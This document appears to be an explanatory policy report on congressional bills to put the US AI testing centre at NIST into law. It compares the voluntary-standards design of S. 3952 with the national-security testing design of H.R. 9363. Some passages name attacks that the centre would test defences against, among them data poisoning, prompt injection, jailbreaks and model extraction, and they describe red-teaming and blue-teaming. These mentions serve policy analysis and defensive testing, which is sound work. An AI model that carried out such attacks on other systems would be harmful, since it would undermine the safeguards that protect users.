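# Putting the US AI Safety Institute into law: voluntary best practices, technical assistance and model testing

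## The centre today and what it means to put it in law

The Department of Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test artificial intelligence (AI) models and write technical guidance about them. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models from leading developers, often before public release, with the developers' agreement. No law requires developers to take part, and Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre.

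Since 2024 members of both parties have tried to codify the centre, which means giving an office created by the executive branch a basis in an act of Congress. The sponsors broadly agree that the centre should outlast any one administration, but they disagree about whether it should write voluntary guidance, test models for threats to national security, or set requirements that developers must meet. By 4 December 2026 none of their bills had become law.

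### A measurement agency and its AI office

NIST is the federal government's measurement agency. It supplies the calibration services, reference materials and official time that American laboratories and factories use to check their instruments, and it helps industry agree on technical standards. It is not a regulator and does not license products or issue fines. Companies follow its guidance because they find it useful, or because a contract or another agency's rule requires them to.

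Congress gave NIST a role in AI before the centre existed. Section 22A of the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. 278h-1), which dates from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, directs the agency to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI and to develop a voluntary framework for managing its risks. It does not mention a safety institute or give NIST any power over developers. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to write guidelines and best practices for safe AI, including guidelines for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails). Within days, the department announced the AI Safety Institute to do this work.

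A president can use an executive order to direct how an agency uses its existing powers, but not to give it new ones. The institute could exist without a statute of its own because a department head may set up an office and staff it from available funds, as long as its work falls within tasks that Congress has already assigned. The department head may also rename, redirect or close the office. President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but Section 22A remained in force and the centre continued to operate.

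The institute survived, but its brief changed. In 2023 it was meant to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. When the administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, officials described the change as a shift towards innovation and standards. In its statement at the time, Commerce also narrowed the focus to demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and added the assessment of foreign AI systems. One of the centre's early products compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones.

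It is less clear how much the daily work changed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has sponsored most of the House bills on the subject, told a hearing early in 2026 that the office had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. The centre's May 2026 announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, partly supports him. It reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and the announcement also states that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect his directives, so a secretary's instruction was enough to reopen its terms with developers.

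The third name came with a wider change of vocabulary. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026. The page lists the familiar work of research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices.

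The centre's leadership has changed as quickly as its name. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that the centre's director, Chris Fall, left after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, stepped in as acting head. In October a Reuters report published by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed an account in The Information of a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and neither this move nor the change of director needed a vote in Congress.

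### What a statute does, and what money does

Obernolte's argument for codification starts from this instability. At the hearing that MeriTalk covered, he said it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and that the work calls for a long-term mission. Kratsios, testifying for the administration, agreed that codifying the centre was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, though he wanted the centre to concentrate on standards. If Congress set the centre's name and duties in statute, only Congress could change them, and a secretary could no longer abolish the centre by memorandum.

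A statute would not by itself fund the centre, because Congress handles programmes and money in separate laws. An authorization permits a programme and may name a sum for it, while an appropriation provides the money, usually for one year at a time. In principle authorization comes first, but Congress often funds activities that it has never specifically authorized, including the centre. According to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the spending package for fiscal 2026 allowed up to $10 million for the centre and required at least $55 million for NIST's existing AI measurement programmes.

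A centre can also have a legal basis without the money to operate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Appropriators could still provide less than that, or nothing. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), explicitly makes the duty to establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also contains a sunset clause that would end the centre's legal basis six years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

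### How far the bills have come

A bill on NIST normally goes first to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee or the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee. Committee members may amend it in a session called a markup, then vote on whether to send it on. Many bills never get that vote. Chamber leaders then decide whether the bill "reaches the floor", meaning that the full membership considers it. The House decides by simple majority, but most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

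A bill has to complete the whole legislative process within one two-year Congress. Any bill the 119th Congress has not enacted when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce a new one. Two codification bills from 2024 lapsed this way in January 2025, after committees in each chamber had approved them.

| Bill | Date | Lead sponsors | Furthest recorded stage | Design |
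|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | April 2024 | Sens. Cantwell (D), Young (R) | Senate committee approval, July 2024; lapsed | Voluntary standards and evaluation |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | September 2024 | Rep. Obernolte (R) | House committee approval, September 2024; lapsed | Measurement research at NIST |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | 26 February 2026 | Sens. Young (R), Cantwell (D) | Referral to Senate Commerce Committee | Voluntary standards, evaluations and testbeds |
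| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | 27 April 2026 | Reps. Lieu (D), Obernolte (R) | Introduction | Voluntary best practices, no regulatory power |
| Great American AI Act | 2 June 2026 | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft | Centre administers audits and transparency rules |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | 18 June 2026 | Rep. Obernolte (R) | House committee approval, 25 June 2026 | Evaluation centre with "security" in its name |
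| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Reps. Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) | Introduction | Binding duties on frontier developers |
| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Published outline | House outline, separate from Sen. Warner's plan of the same name |

The bills share a good deal of text. S. 3952 revives the 2024 Senate bill. It has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors (U.S. Senate, 2026). congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes most of the bill's activities as voluntary, including the testbeds, which are facilities equipped for repeatable tests of AI systems. H.R. 8516 combines more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PYMNTS traces many of them to the December 2024 report of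 a bipartisan House task force that Lieu and Obernolte led together.

The design changed in June with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft includes text from the Senate's voluntary bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but it also adds mandatory duties for developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, reads the draft as moving the centre out of NIST and giving it a "quasi-regulatory" role. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the centre would still write voluntary guidance. The centre would also license independent verification organizations, private auditors that check whether developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of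 their time) follow the transparency rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) calls the centre the "lead administrator" of the safety regime in a question-and-answer sheet.

By late July, the centre's charter and the proposed duties on AI developers were moving in separate bills. H.R. 9363 would put the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports from developers, depending on their size. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) highlights the power the act would give the Commerce secretary to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation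 (FAI) sees no need for the FRONTIER Act to serve as the centre's charter as well. It wants Congress to invest heavily in the centre's technical capacity and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest of the pending bills. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, a week after its introduction, but put off deciding how much money to authorize. Roll Call reports that Obernolte expected to settle the amount once the bill was ready for "some floor action". In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the committee vote as the latest action. No bill in the table has a recorded floor vote.

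That leaves the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress rarely fails to pass it. Section 22A became law this way, as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2021. The fiscal 2027 bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators had not yet produced a final text when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) appeared on 17 November. The AI additions described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) restrict chip exports to China, and none would put the centre into law. Negotiators could still add such a provision, but there is no sign that they will.

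### After the November elections

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues put the margins on 1 December at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even voting together, Democrats would be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. President Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He prefers arrangements such as the voluntary accord on safety audits that he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September. A statute in 2027 will therefore need some Republican support, and either the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

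Some Republicans would rather act before the majority changes. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to get a summer AI bill through the House before 3 January. The terms it describes, a centre under the Commerce Department with $100 million a year, match the June draft. Trahan, his Democratic partner, published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revision would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal rules do, whereas the bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own substantive duties in the areas it covers. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI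 focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating a separate safety bill in the Senate in September.

The new majority will also have power over the centre without passing a law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the majority's committees will ask how the centre's two name changes have altered its mission, and whether staff and leadership changes have weakened its capacity and independence.

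### Four answers to the same question

There are four main positions in the debate. Advocates of a standards centre want Congress to confirm NIST's traditional role in AI: measurement research, best practices, and technical standards that industry adopts by choice. Advocates of a security centre want it to put model testing first, with developers giving access by agreement, and to work closely with the defence and intelligence agencies. Opponents of a statute would leave the centre as it is or abolish it. The fourth group thinks voluntary testing is not enough for the most dangerous systems and would require developers to submit them for testing.

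The sharpest disagreement is over whether testing should be mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the choice between mandatory and voluntary safeguards a central disagreement in AI policy. His bill would assign the mandatory reviews to the National Security Agency, so supporting mandatory testing does not necessarily mean supporting a stronger centre at NIST. Supporters of voluntary testing also disagree over whether the centre's small staff should put guidance or security work first. And people who agree on the mission can still disagree over whether the centre should stay in a measurement agency, whose reputation rests on neutrality, or move closer to the officials who decide what happens when a model fails a test.

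## The case for a standards and best-practices centre

The Future of AI Innovation Act is the most detailed plan for a centre that measures and advises but does not regulate. S. 3952, the version that Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced in February 2026, would add a section 22B to the NIST Act, immediately after the section that covers the agency's AI work. NIST's director would have 90 days from enactment to establish the centre. Its mission would be to help companies and federal agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". Those practices could inform the work of standards development organizations, where companies and independent experts negotiate technical standards.

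The centre's mission concerns how people assess AI systems, not which systems they may build or sell. A best practice might be a method for measuring how often a chatbot invents facts, or a procedure for attacking a model before release to test its safeguards. The centre would help develop these methods, and each developer or buyer would decide whether to use them.

The bill would also write the name Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation into law, so passing it unchanged would reverse the latest renaming.

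### Seventeen functions

Section 22B lists 17 functions, lettered (A) to (Q). Because the centre's functions "include" these items, it could also take on related work that served its mission.

Guidance and metrics make up the largest group. Under function (F), the centre would catalogue the metrics and evaluation methods that industry and academia already use, test whether they work, and document tools for assessing reliability, accuracy and robustness. A hospital choosing between two products learns little from their scores if the vendors measured accuracy differently, and a shared test helps little if it is faulty. Under function (E), the centre would develop tools and voluntary guidelines for detecting and labelling synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that software has generated or heavily altered) and for tracing its origin, for instance with watermarks, which are embedded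 signals that are hard to remove. It would also examine safeguards against cyberattacks on AI systems (J) and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats (K). Function (N) covers minimum quality standards for scientific training data, and function (Q) covers techniques and metrics that promote AI development in general.

Four of the centre's functions amount to technical assistance. It would build a capacity for blue-teaming (D), the defensive counterpart of red-teaming. Blue teams look for weaknesses in an organization's AI system and advise on how to fix them. The centre would publish security tools and guidelines for people who maintain the systems on which developers train models (C). These would cover data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data. It would work with the Department of Homeland Security and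 its cybersecurity agency to produce a toolkit for preparing for and recovering from cyber incidents that involve AI (L). It would also produce resources that help federal agencies run their own evaluations (H), so that a department buying software to sort benefit claims could test it on the kinds of claims it handles.

The centre would carry out its own evaluations under function (A), using only public or volunteered information. Function (B) adds support for red-teaming and for building test environments with allied countries. Together, they cover the testing of unreleased models that the centre already does by agreement with developers, but no clause sets how many models the centre should assess, which ones, or whether it should do so before release. A future director could limit the work to models already on the market and still be carrying out function (A).

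The centre would also bring agencies and companies together twice a year to compare methods for building evaluations and to speed up the adoption of national standards in fields such as biotechnology, agriculture and health care (I). It would coordinate with similar institutes abroad as well (G).

The remaining three are harder to connect to the mission. The centre would work with the Department of Labor to list high-priority occupations for AI training (M), examine weak points in the supply of chips and other hardware (O), and look at how the government could use AI against fraud (P). All three may be useful, but a small office would have to find time for them alongside work that no other agency does.

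### Members, standards and the limit on power

Within 180 days of enactment, NIST's director would also have to set up a consortium to support the centre. Its members would come from universities, federal laboratories, civil society and companies of all sizes, including those that develop, deploy, evaluate or use AI. The director would consult them at least once a quarter and report to Congress every year on their contributions. The consortium would have no vote over the centre's guidance. It would be valuable because it would bring practical knowledge to the people writing test methods and give firms without lobbyists in Washington a regular way to be heard.

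The director would also support the development of "voluntary, consensus-based" technical standards for testing the parts of an AI system. The bill suggests six subjects, to be covered as the director sees fit:

- the physical infrastructure for training or developing AI, including cloud infrastructure;
- the physical infrastructure for running it;
- the data used for training;
- the data used to evaluate whether a trained system works and deserves trust;
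- trained or partly trained models, and the software built from them;
- human-in-the-loop testing, in which people take part in the test alongside the system.

Because the standards would cover partly trained models, they could apply to a system well before it becomes a product. A developer that failed to meet them would face no automatic consequences. Under a "rule of construction", an instruction to courts on how to read a law, section 22B gives the director no new enforcement authority. NIST would therefore gain no new power to demand a model, order a repair or fine a company. Confidentiality rules would protect material that companies choose to share.

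That limit applies only to the NIST director and only under this section, so another agency could still act under its own laws, and a later act of Congress could make a voluntary standard compulsory. The bill also bars any entity owned, controlled or influenced by the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from using the centre's resources. The centre could still study such an entity's products from public information, as it did when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones.

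### The testbed programme

Section 102 would create a separate programme of testbeds. The under secretary of commerce who heads NIST and the secretary of energy would lead it jointly, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. They would have a year to set it up and could build on an existing programme. NIST would contribute its measurement methods, and the Energy Department would contribute its national laboratories' computing power and expertise. NIST would normally have to reimburse the department for these resources. Section 102 does not put the centre in charge of any of this work.

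Vendors of foundation models, and of software agents and robots that contain them, could use the testbeds through a voluntary test programme. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The tests would cover models that work with text, images, audio, video, software code or a mixture of these. Section 102 would not require anyone to disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or privileged material.

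The bill gives unusual attention to the cost of testing for legislation of this kind. Officials would have to work out how much computing power each evaluation needs, look for ways to reduce it, and automate tests so that others can repeat them. Where practicable, they would design tests that need high, medium and low amounts of computing power. A national laboratory might run a high-compute test on a new frontier model, while a university or a small firm ran a low-compute one on its own machines. The bill's stated aims include a "third-party ecosystem", meaning a market of independent testers, which is hard to build if only the largest companies can afford the tests.

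The bill would also leave plenty of room for security testing. Officials would have to give priority to finding security vulnerabilities, in classified facilities if necessary. The listed subjects include autonomous offensive hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and dangers to critical infrastructure. Officials would also have to consider how their tests apply to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, because these models could help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon. They would have to hold a hackathon, a short event at which participants try to find flaws, but developers would not have to take part.

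Three years after the programme starts, its leaders would have to evaluate it and send their findings to Congress. The bill sets two measures of success: how well the programme encourages collaboration and partnerships, and how much it affects the integration and use of AI in government and business. Neither includes the flaws that the tests uncover or the changes that developers make as a result, so a testbed could do well on both without finding anything important. Section 102, which covers the testbeds, would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, but section 22B, which covers the centre, has no end date.

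Title I of the bill, which contains both the centre and the testbeds, does not specify a funding amount. Appropriators could still fund the work, but the bill gives them no figure to start from. The centre's $10 million ceiling for fiscal 2026, divided evenly among 17 functions, would provide less than $600,000 for each, before any spending on testbeds.

Title III of S. 3952 would give some help with staffing. It would double, from 15 to 30, the number of critical technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority that lets it set their pay, and would extend that authority to the end of 2035. But the authority covers all of NIST, so the centre would have to compete with the agency's other laboratories for those places.

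### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains both the text that Cantwell introduced in April 2024, struck through, and the committee's replacement. The largest cuts came in that replacement, while Democrats still controlled the Senate and months before the Trump administration removed "safety" from the centre's name.

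| Feature | Introduced, April 2024 | Committee text, 2024 | Introduced, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Mission | Best practices, technical assistance for federal AI use, guidelines to promote standards and innovation | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
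| Listed functions | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| Leadership | Separate director with power to hire staff | No separate post created | No separate post created |
| Testbed programme ends | No date | After seven years | After seven years |

Under the April text, the institute would have researched how to measure safety, explainability, privacy and other properties of AI systems, and performed "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations". It would also have helped agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm, and written guidelines on privacy rights. Its tests of foundation models would have covered bias as well as accuracy, with public reports of the findings where officials thought them appropriate. The committee removed all of this, along with the institute's power to accept gifts, which might have brought in outside money but could also have raised doubts about its independence.

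Among other changes, the committee added human-in-the-loop testing to the list of subjects for standards, opened the test programme to vendors of agents and robots, and added the confidentiality rules and the ban on entities controlled by certain foreign governments.

The 2026 bill keeps most of the committee's structure and adds ten functions, (H) to (Q). The resources for agencies that want to test their own systems restore part of the technical assistance that the April text had made a central purpose. The additions on cyberattacks, weapons and hardware reflect a greater concern with security. The hackathon is also new. The word "safety" is gone from the title and does not appear anywhere in the proposed section 22B. In 2024 the committee had already changed "safe development" to "reliable and secure development", and the new bill shortens this to "secure development". The centre can still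 study other dangers, since a robust assessment can still reveal unreliable behaviour, but a director who wants to do so has less support in the text.

Every revision of the bill since the committee's has left the institute's leadership unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), which compares the Senate bill with that year's House counterpart, notes that the committee text requires "the Director" to establish the institute without defining the term, while the testbed section uses the same word for the head of the National Science Foundation. The term most naturally refers to NIST's director, since section 22B would be part of the NIST Act. The 2026 bill keeps this wording and does not create a director for the centre itself, although a later section mentions one in passing. The secretary of commerce and NIST would therefore remain free to choose and replace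 the centre's leaders.

The sponsors' summary does not fully reflect these edits. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) promises "clear transparency documentation standards" for AI systems. The April 2024 bill had a function on transparency documentation, but none of the 17 functions in the 2026 bill mentions it. The centre could probably still write such guidance, because its list of functions is open-ended, but the bill would not require it to.

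### What this would mean for a small company

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells hospitals an AI agent that answers patients' questions about their bills. The company built the agent by adapting a foundation model it licenses from a large developer.

If the bill became law, the company could start with any security guidelines, incident toolkit and catalogue of test methods the centre had published. It could apply to join the consortium, where it might argue that a proposed test was too expensive for a firm of its size. It could ask for a blue-team review if it suspected that an outsider could trick the agent into revealing another patient's details. Because it sells an agent built on a foundation model, it could also apply to the voluntary test programme, and perhaps run a low-cost version of a test itself whenever it updated the product.

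The company could ask for all of these things, but the bill does not require the centre to accept every request, and with little money the centre would have to choose between them. The company could not expect a government seal of approval, because the bill creates no certificate. It also could not demand to see confidential results from tests of the large developer's model, even if those results bore directly on its own product. It might get only aggregated information with the identifying details removed.

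However, NIST could not use this bill to make the company submit its agent for testing, hand over its code, follow a guideline or delay a release. If a voluntary test exposed a serious flaw, the company would decide whether to fix it. A hospital might still refuse to buy an agent that had not passed a test based on the centre's methods, and a regulator with authority over patient data could investigate a leak under existing law. Much of the bill's practical effect would depend on whether buyers insist on such tests and whether companies follow voluntary guidance.

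### Why its supporters want this design

Young and Cantwell present the bill as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. In the announcement from Young's office, Young speaks of a "global race" and of technology that reflects American values. Cantwell focuses more on what the centre would produce, arguing that voluntary standards, new assessment tools and testing would speed up progress while "helping companies and consumers better use AI in a safe and secure manner". Young's office also links the new version to President Trump's AI Action Plan and calls the renaming of the centre "pro-innovation".

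The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes a 2024 letter in which more than 45 companies, technology groups and safety advocates urged Congress to make the institute permanent. "Without an organization like AISI, the US risks ceding leadership to other countries", they wrote, because allies and rivals were already developing their own metrics, definitions, standards and testbeds. As in other industries, companies that sell abroad have to meet tests that foreign buyers recognize, and a country that helps write those tests can make sure they suit its own products and values.

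The signatories also borrowed a line from the institute: "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation". Each step in this causal chain can fail. A safer product earns trust only if customers can tell that it is safer, which common measurements can help them do. Trust then increases adoption only if customers were held back by a lack of it, rather than by price or a shortage of staff who know how to use the product. The letter's claim is most plausible for hospitals, banks and government agencies, which have a lot to lose from a bad purchase and often lack the expertise to test a model themselves. It is less plausible for consumers, many of whom took up chatbots long before there was any agreed way to test them.

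The claim's great political advantage is that it gives people with different aims a reason to support the same office. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* lists among the 2026 bill's backers a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, and two advocacy organizations, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, called the 2024 bill "a commendable step" in *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation in Federal Government*. Such agreement is easier when nobody has to accept a new obligation. It can also conceal differences. R Street welcomed the institute's planned research into model safety, which the Senate committee later cut from the list of functions.

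The bill has not moved far despite broad approval. The committee passed the 2024 version by voice vote as part of a package, and that version eventually had nine Senate sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. The 2026 version started with four sponsors. At the end of August, the bill tracker Modern Action still listed it as in committee, with the printing of a corrected copy as its latest action.

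At the hearing where he backed codification, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, urged the centre to "focus on what NIST is really good at". His reason, according to MeriTalk, was that good standards from the centre and NIST "ultimately will empower the proliferation of this technology across many industries". He reaches the same conclusion as the 2024 coalition without starting from safety. For him, standards are useful because they make AI easier to sell, buy and combine with other systems.

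His view is also this design's best defence against the criticism that voluntary work is too weak. NIST has few rivals in measurement and a long record of getting competing companies to agree on technical methods. Companies may speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them, and a guideline can change much faster than a statute when models improve every few months. If the centre also had to judge whether companies were complying with the law, they might be less open with it, and its advice on how to measure a risk would be harder to separate from the government's decision on whether to accept that risk.

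At the same hearing, Obernolte gave a different reason for keeping the centre. He called its evaluation of models essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", meaning the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine, finance and aviation. Those agencies would need results they could act on, as well as standards that companies might adopt. S. 3952 would allow the centre to pursue both his priority and Kratsios's, but it leaves the head of NIST to decide which comes first.

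## The case for a national-security testing centre

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would put evaluation first. It would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST and give its director a list of duties, most of them about what a hostile state or a criminal could do with a powerful AI system. The bill uses "shall" for the whole list, so every duty would be mandatory for the director, but it would place no duties on developers. This would be the centre's fourth name, and its initials would return to CAISI.

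H.R. 9363 grew out of the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The centre's charter went to the Science Committee without the draft's plan for the centre to license private auditors, so the centre would test models but have no policing role.

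### What changed in committee

Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 and replaced its text a week later, at the committee's markup. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* describes his substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". Comparing the introduced text, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) shows that some of the changes went further.

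The substitute replaces the introduced bill's term "covered frontier systems" with "covered artificial intelligence systems", which drops the suggestion that only the most capable general-purpose models count. It also limits the director's duty to assess security to covered systems, whereas the introduced bill included AI systems in general. Finally, it bars developers located in countries that the bill treats as foreign adversaries from signing testing agreements. The introduced text had no such limit, so on its face a Chinese laboratory could have applied.

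The committee also removed the director's duties to publish standards, guidelines and best practices and to consult AI developers beforehand. It replaced the consultation duty with a looser instruction to seek the views of businesses, academics and nonprofits. It cut a set of rules of construction, including one that denied new regulatory authority to every federal, state, local and tribal agency, but kept a shorter clause giving the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Cutting the longer version probably matters little, because an agency needs a law to grant it regulatory power and the bill grants none, but keeping it would have left less to argue about.

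The committee then adopted three amendments from Democrats by voice vote. Bill Foster's amendment provides for standards for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Valerie Foushee's adds research on explainability and interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given answer. George Whitesides's directs the centre to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The committee approved the amended substitute by 29 votes to none. Despite the renaming, the substitute's entry for the table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

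### The director's duties

First on the list, the director would evaluate and improve the protection of covered systems against model serialization attacks, model tampering, data leakage, adversarial prompt injection, model extraction, model jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. Some of these attacks steal a model or corrupt it before anyone uses it, while others get a working model to ignore its safeguards. The director could add to the list.

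The director would also set up a process for developers to volunteer their systems for testing. The tests would evaluate the risks a system may pose to national or economic security, including risks related to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They could be classified or unclassified. Unclassified tests can use only questions and answers that the government is willing to make public, while classified tests let officials compare a model's answers with what weapons scientists and intelligence officers know.

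Some testing would not need the developer's agreement, because the centre could use public versions of a system, as it did with DeepSeek's models. The director would also have to evaluate covered systems developed in the United States and in foreign adversaries, which the bill defines, following a defence procurement law, as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The director would have to evaluate vulnerabilities, flaws and "malign foreign activity" resulting from AI systems too, along with any other system the director considers relevant. The bill does not mention systems from allied countries, so the director could evaluate a French or Canadian model under that last provision or by agreement with its developer.

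The rule on adversaries in H.R. 9363 depends on where a developer is "located", a term the bill does not define. A company with Chinese owners and a head office in Singapore might qualify for a testing agreement, although the director could presumably turn it down. S. 3952 excludes entities that a hostile government owns, controls or influences.

NIST's laboratories would develop standards, guidelines and best practices with help from the centre's director. The subjects include the testing of covered systems, robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to break it), interpretability, and the security of data centres and hardware. The Senate bill instead makes developing best practices the centre's own mission.

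The director would then assess whether developers are adopting this guidance and what prevents others from doing so. This would help because nobody can judge whether voluntary guidelines work without knowing who follows them. But the director could not require companies to share this information, and would have to rely on what they publish or choose to disclose.

Finally, the director would choose milestones and use them to compare the capabilities of American systems with those of adversaries' systems. The Commerce secretary would include a comparison in an annual report to Congress. Members who vote on export controls would then have evidence that did not come from companies that sell chips or models.

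These duties would end five years after enactment. The centre would stay in NIST, at least at first, but the bill lets the Commerce secretary study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency.

### What counts as a covered system

Much of this depends on what counts as a "covered artificial intelligence system", which the bill does not define. The director, acting for the head of NIST, would have 180 days from enactment to publish a definition and could update it later. The introduced bill let the director define the equivalent term, "covered frontier system", without having to involve other agencies. The committee's text requires the director to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It also requires the definition to identify the characteristics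 and capabilities of systems "with national or economic security implications". The definition would also determine who can sign an agreement, because a "covered entity" is one with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate a covered system.

Other bills specify in their own text which systems they cover. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. A company can easily check whether it meets these thresholds, but they measure money rather than the danger H.R. 9363 is meant to address. A small model that a university trained on genetic data could be more useful to a bioterrorist than a far more expensive chatbot. A definition based on capabilities could cover the small model, and the director could change it without waiting for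 Congress.

Leaving the definition to the director and other agencies makes its scope uncertain. "Economic security" could describe almost any popular commercial system, while a cautious director might limit the definition to a handful of models. The timetable is also tight. The director's appointment is due three months after enactment, which could leave only three more months to agree on a text with the other agencies while also carrying out the measurement research that the bill requires. An administration that wanted less testing could later narrow the definition without a vote in Congress.

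A second definition may be in use by then. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, MeriTalk reports. H.R. 9363 does not tie its definition to the order's, so one could cover a model that the other leaves out.

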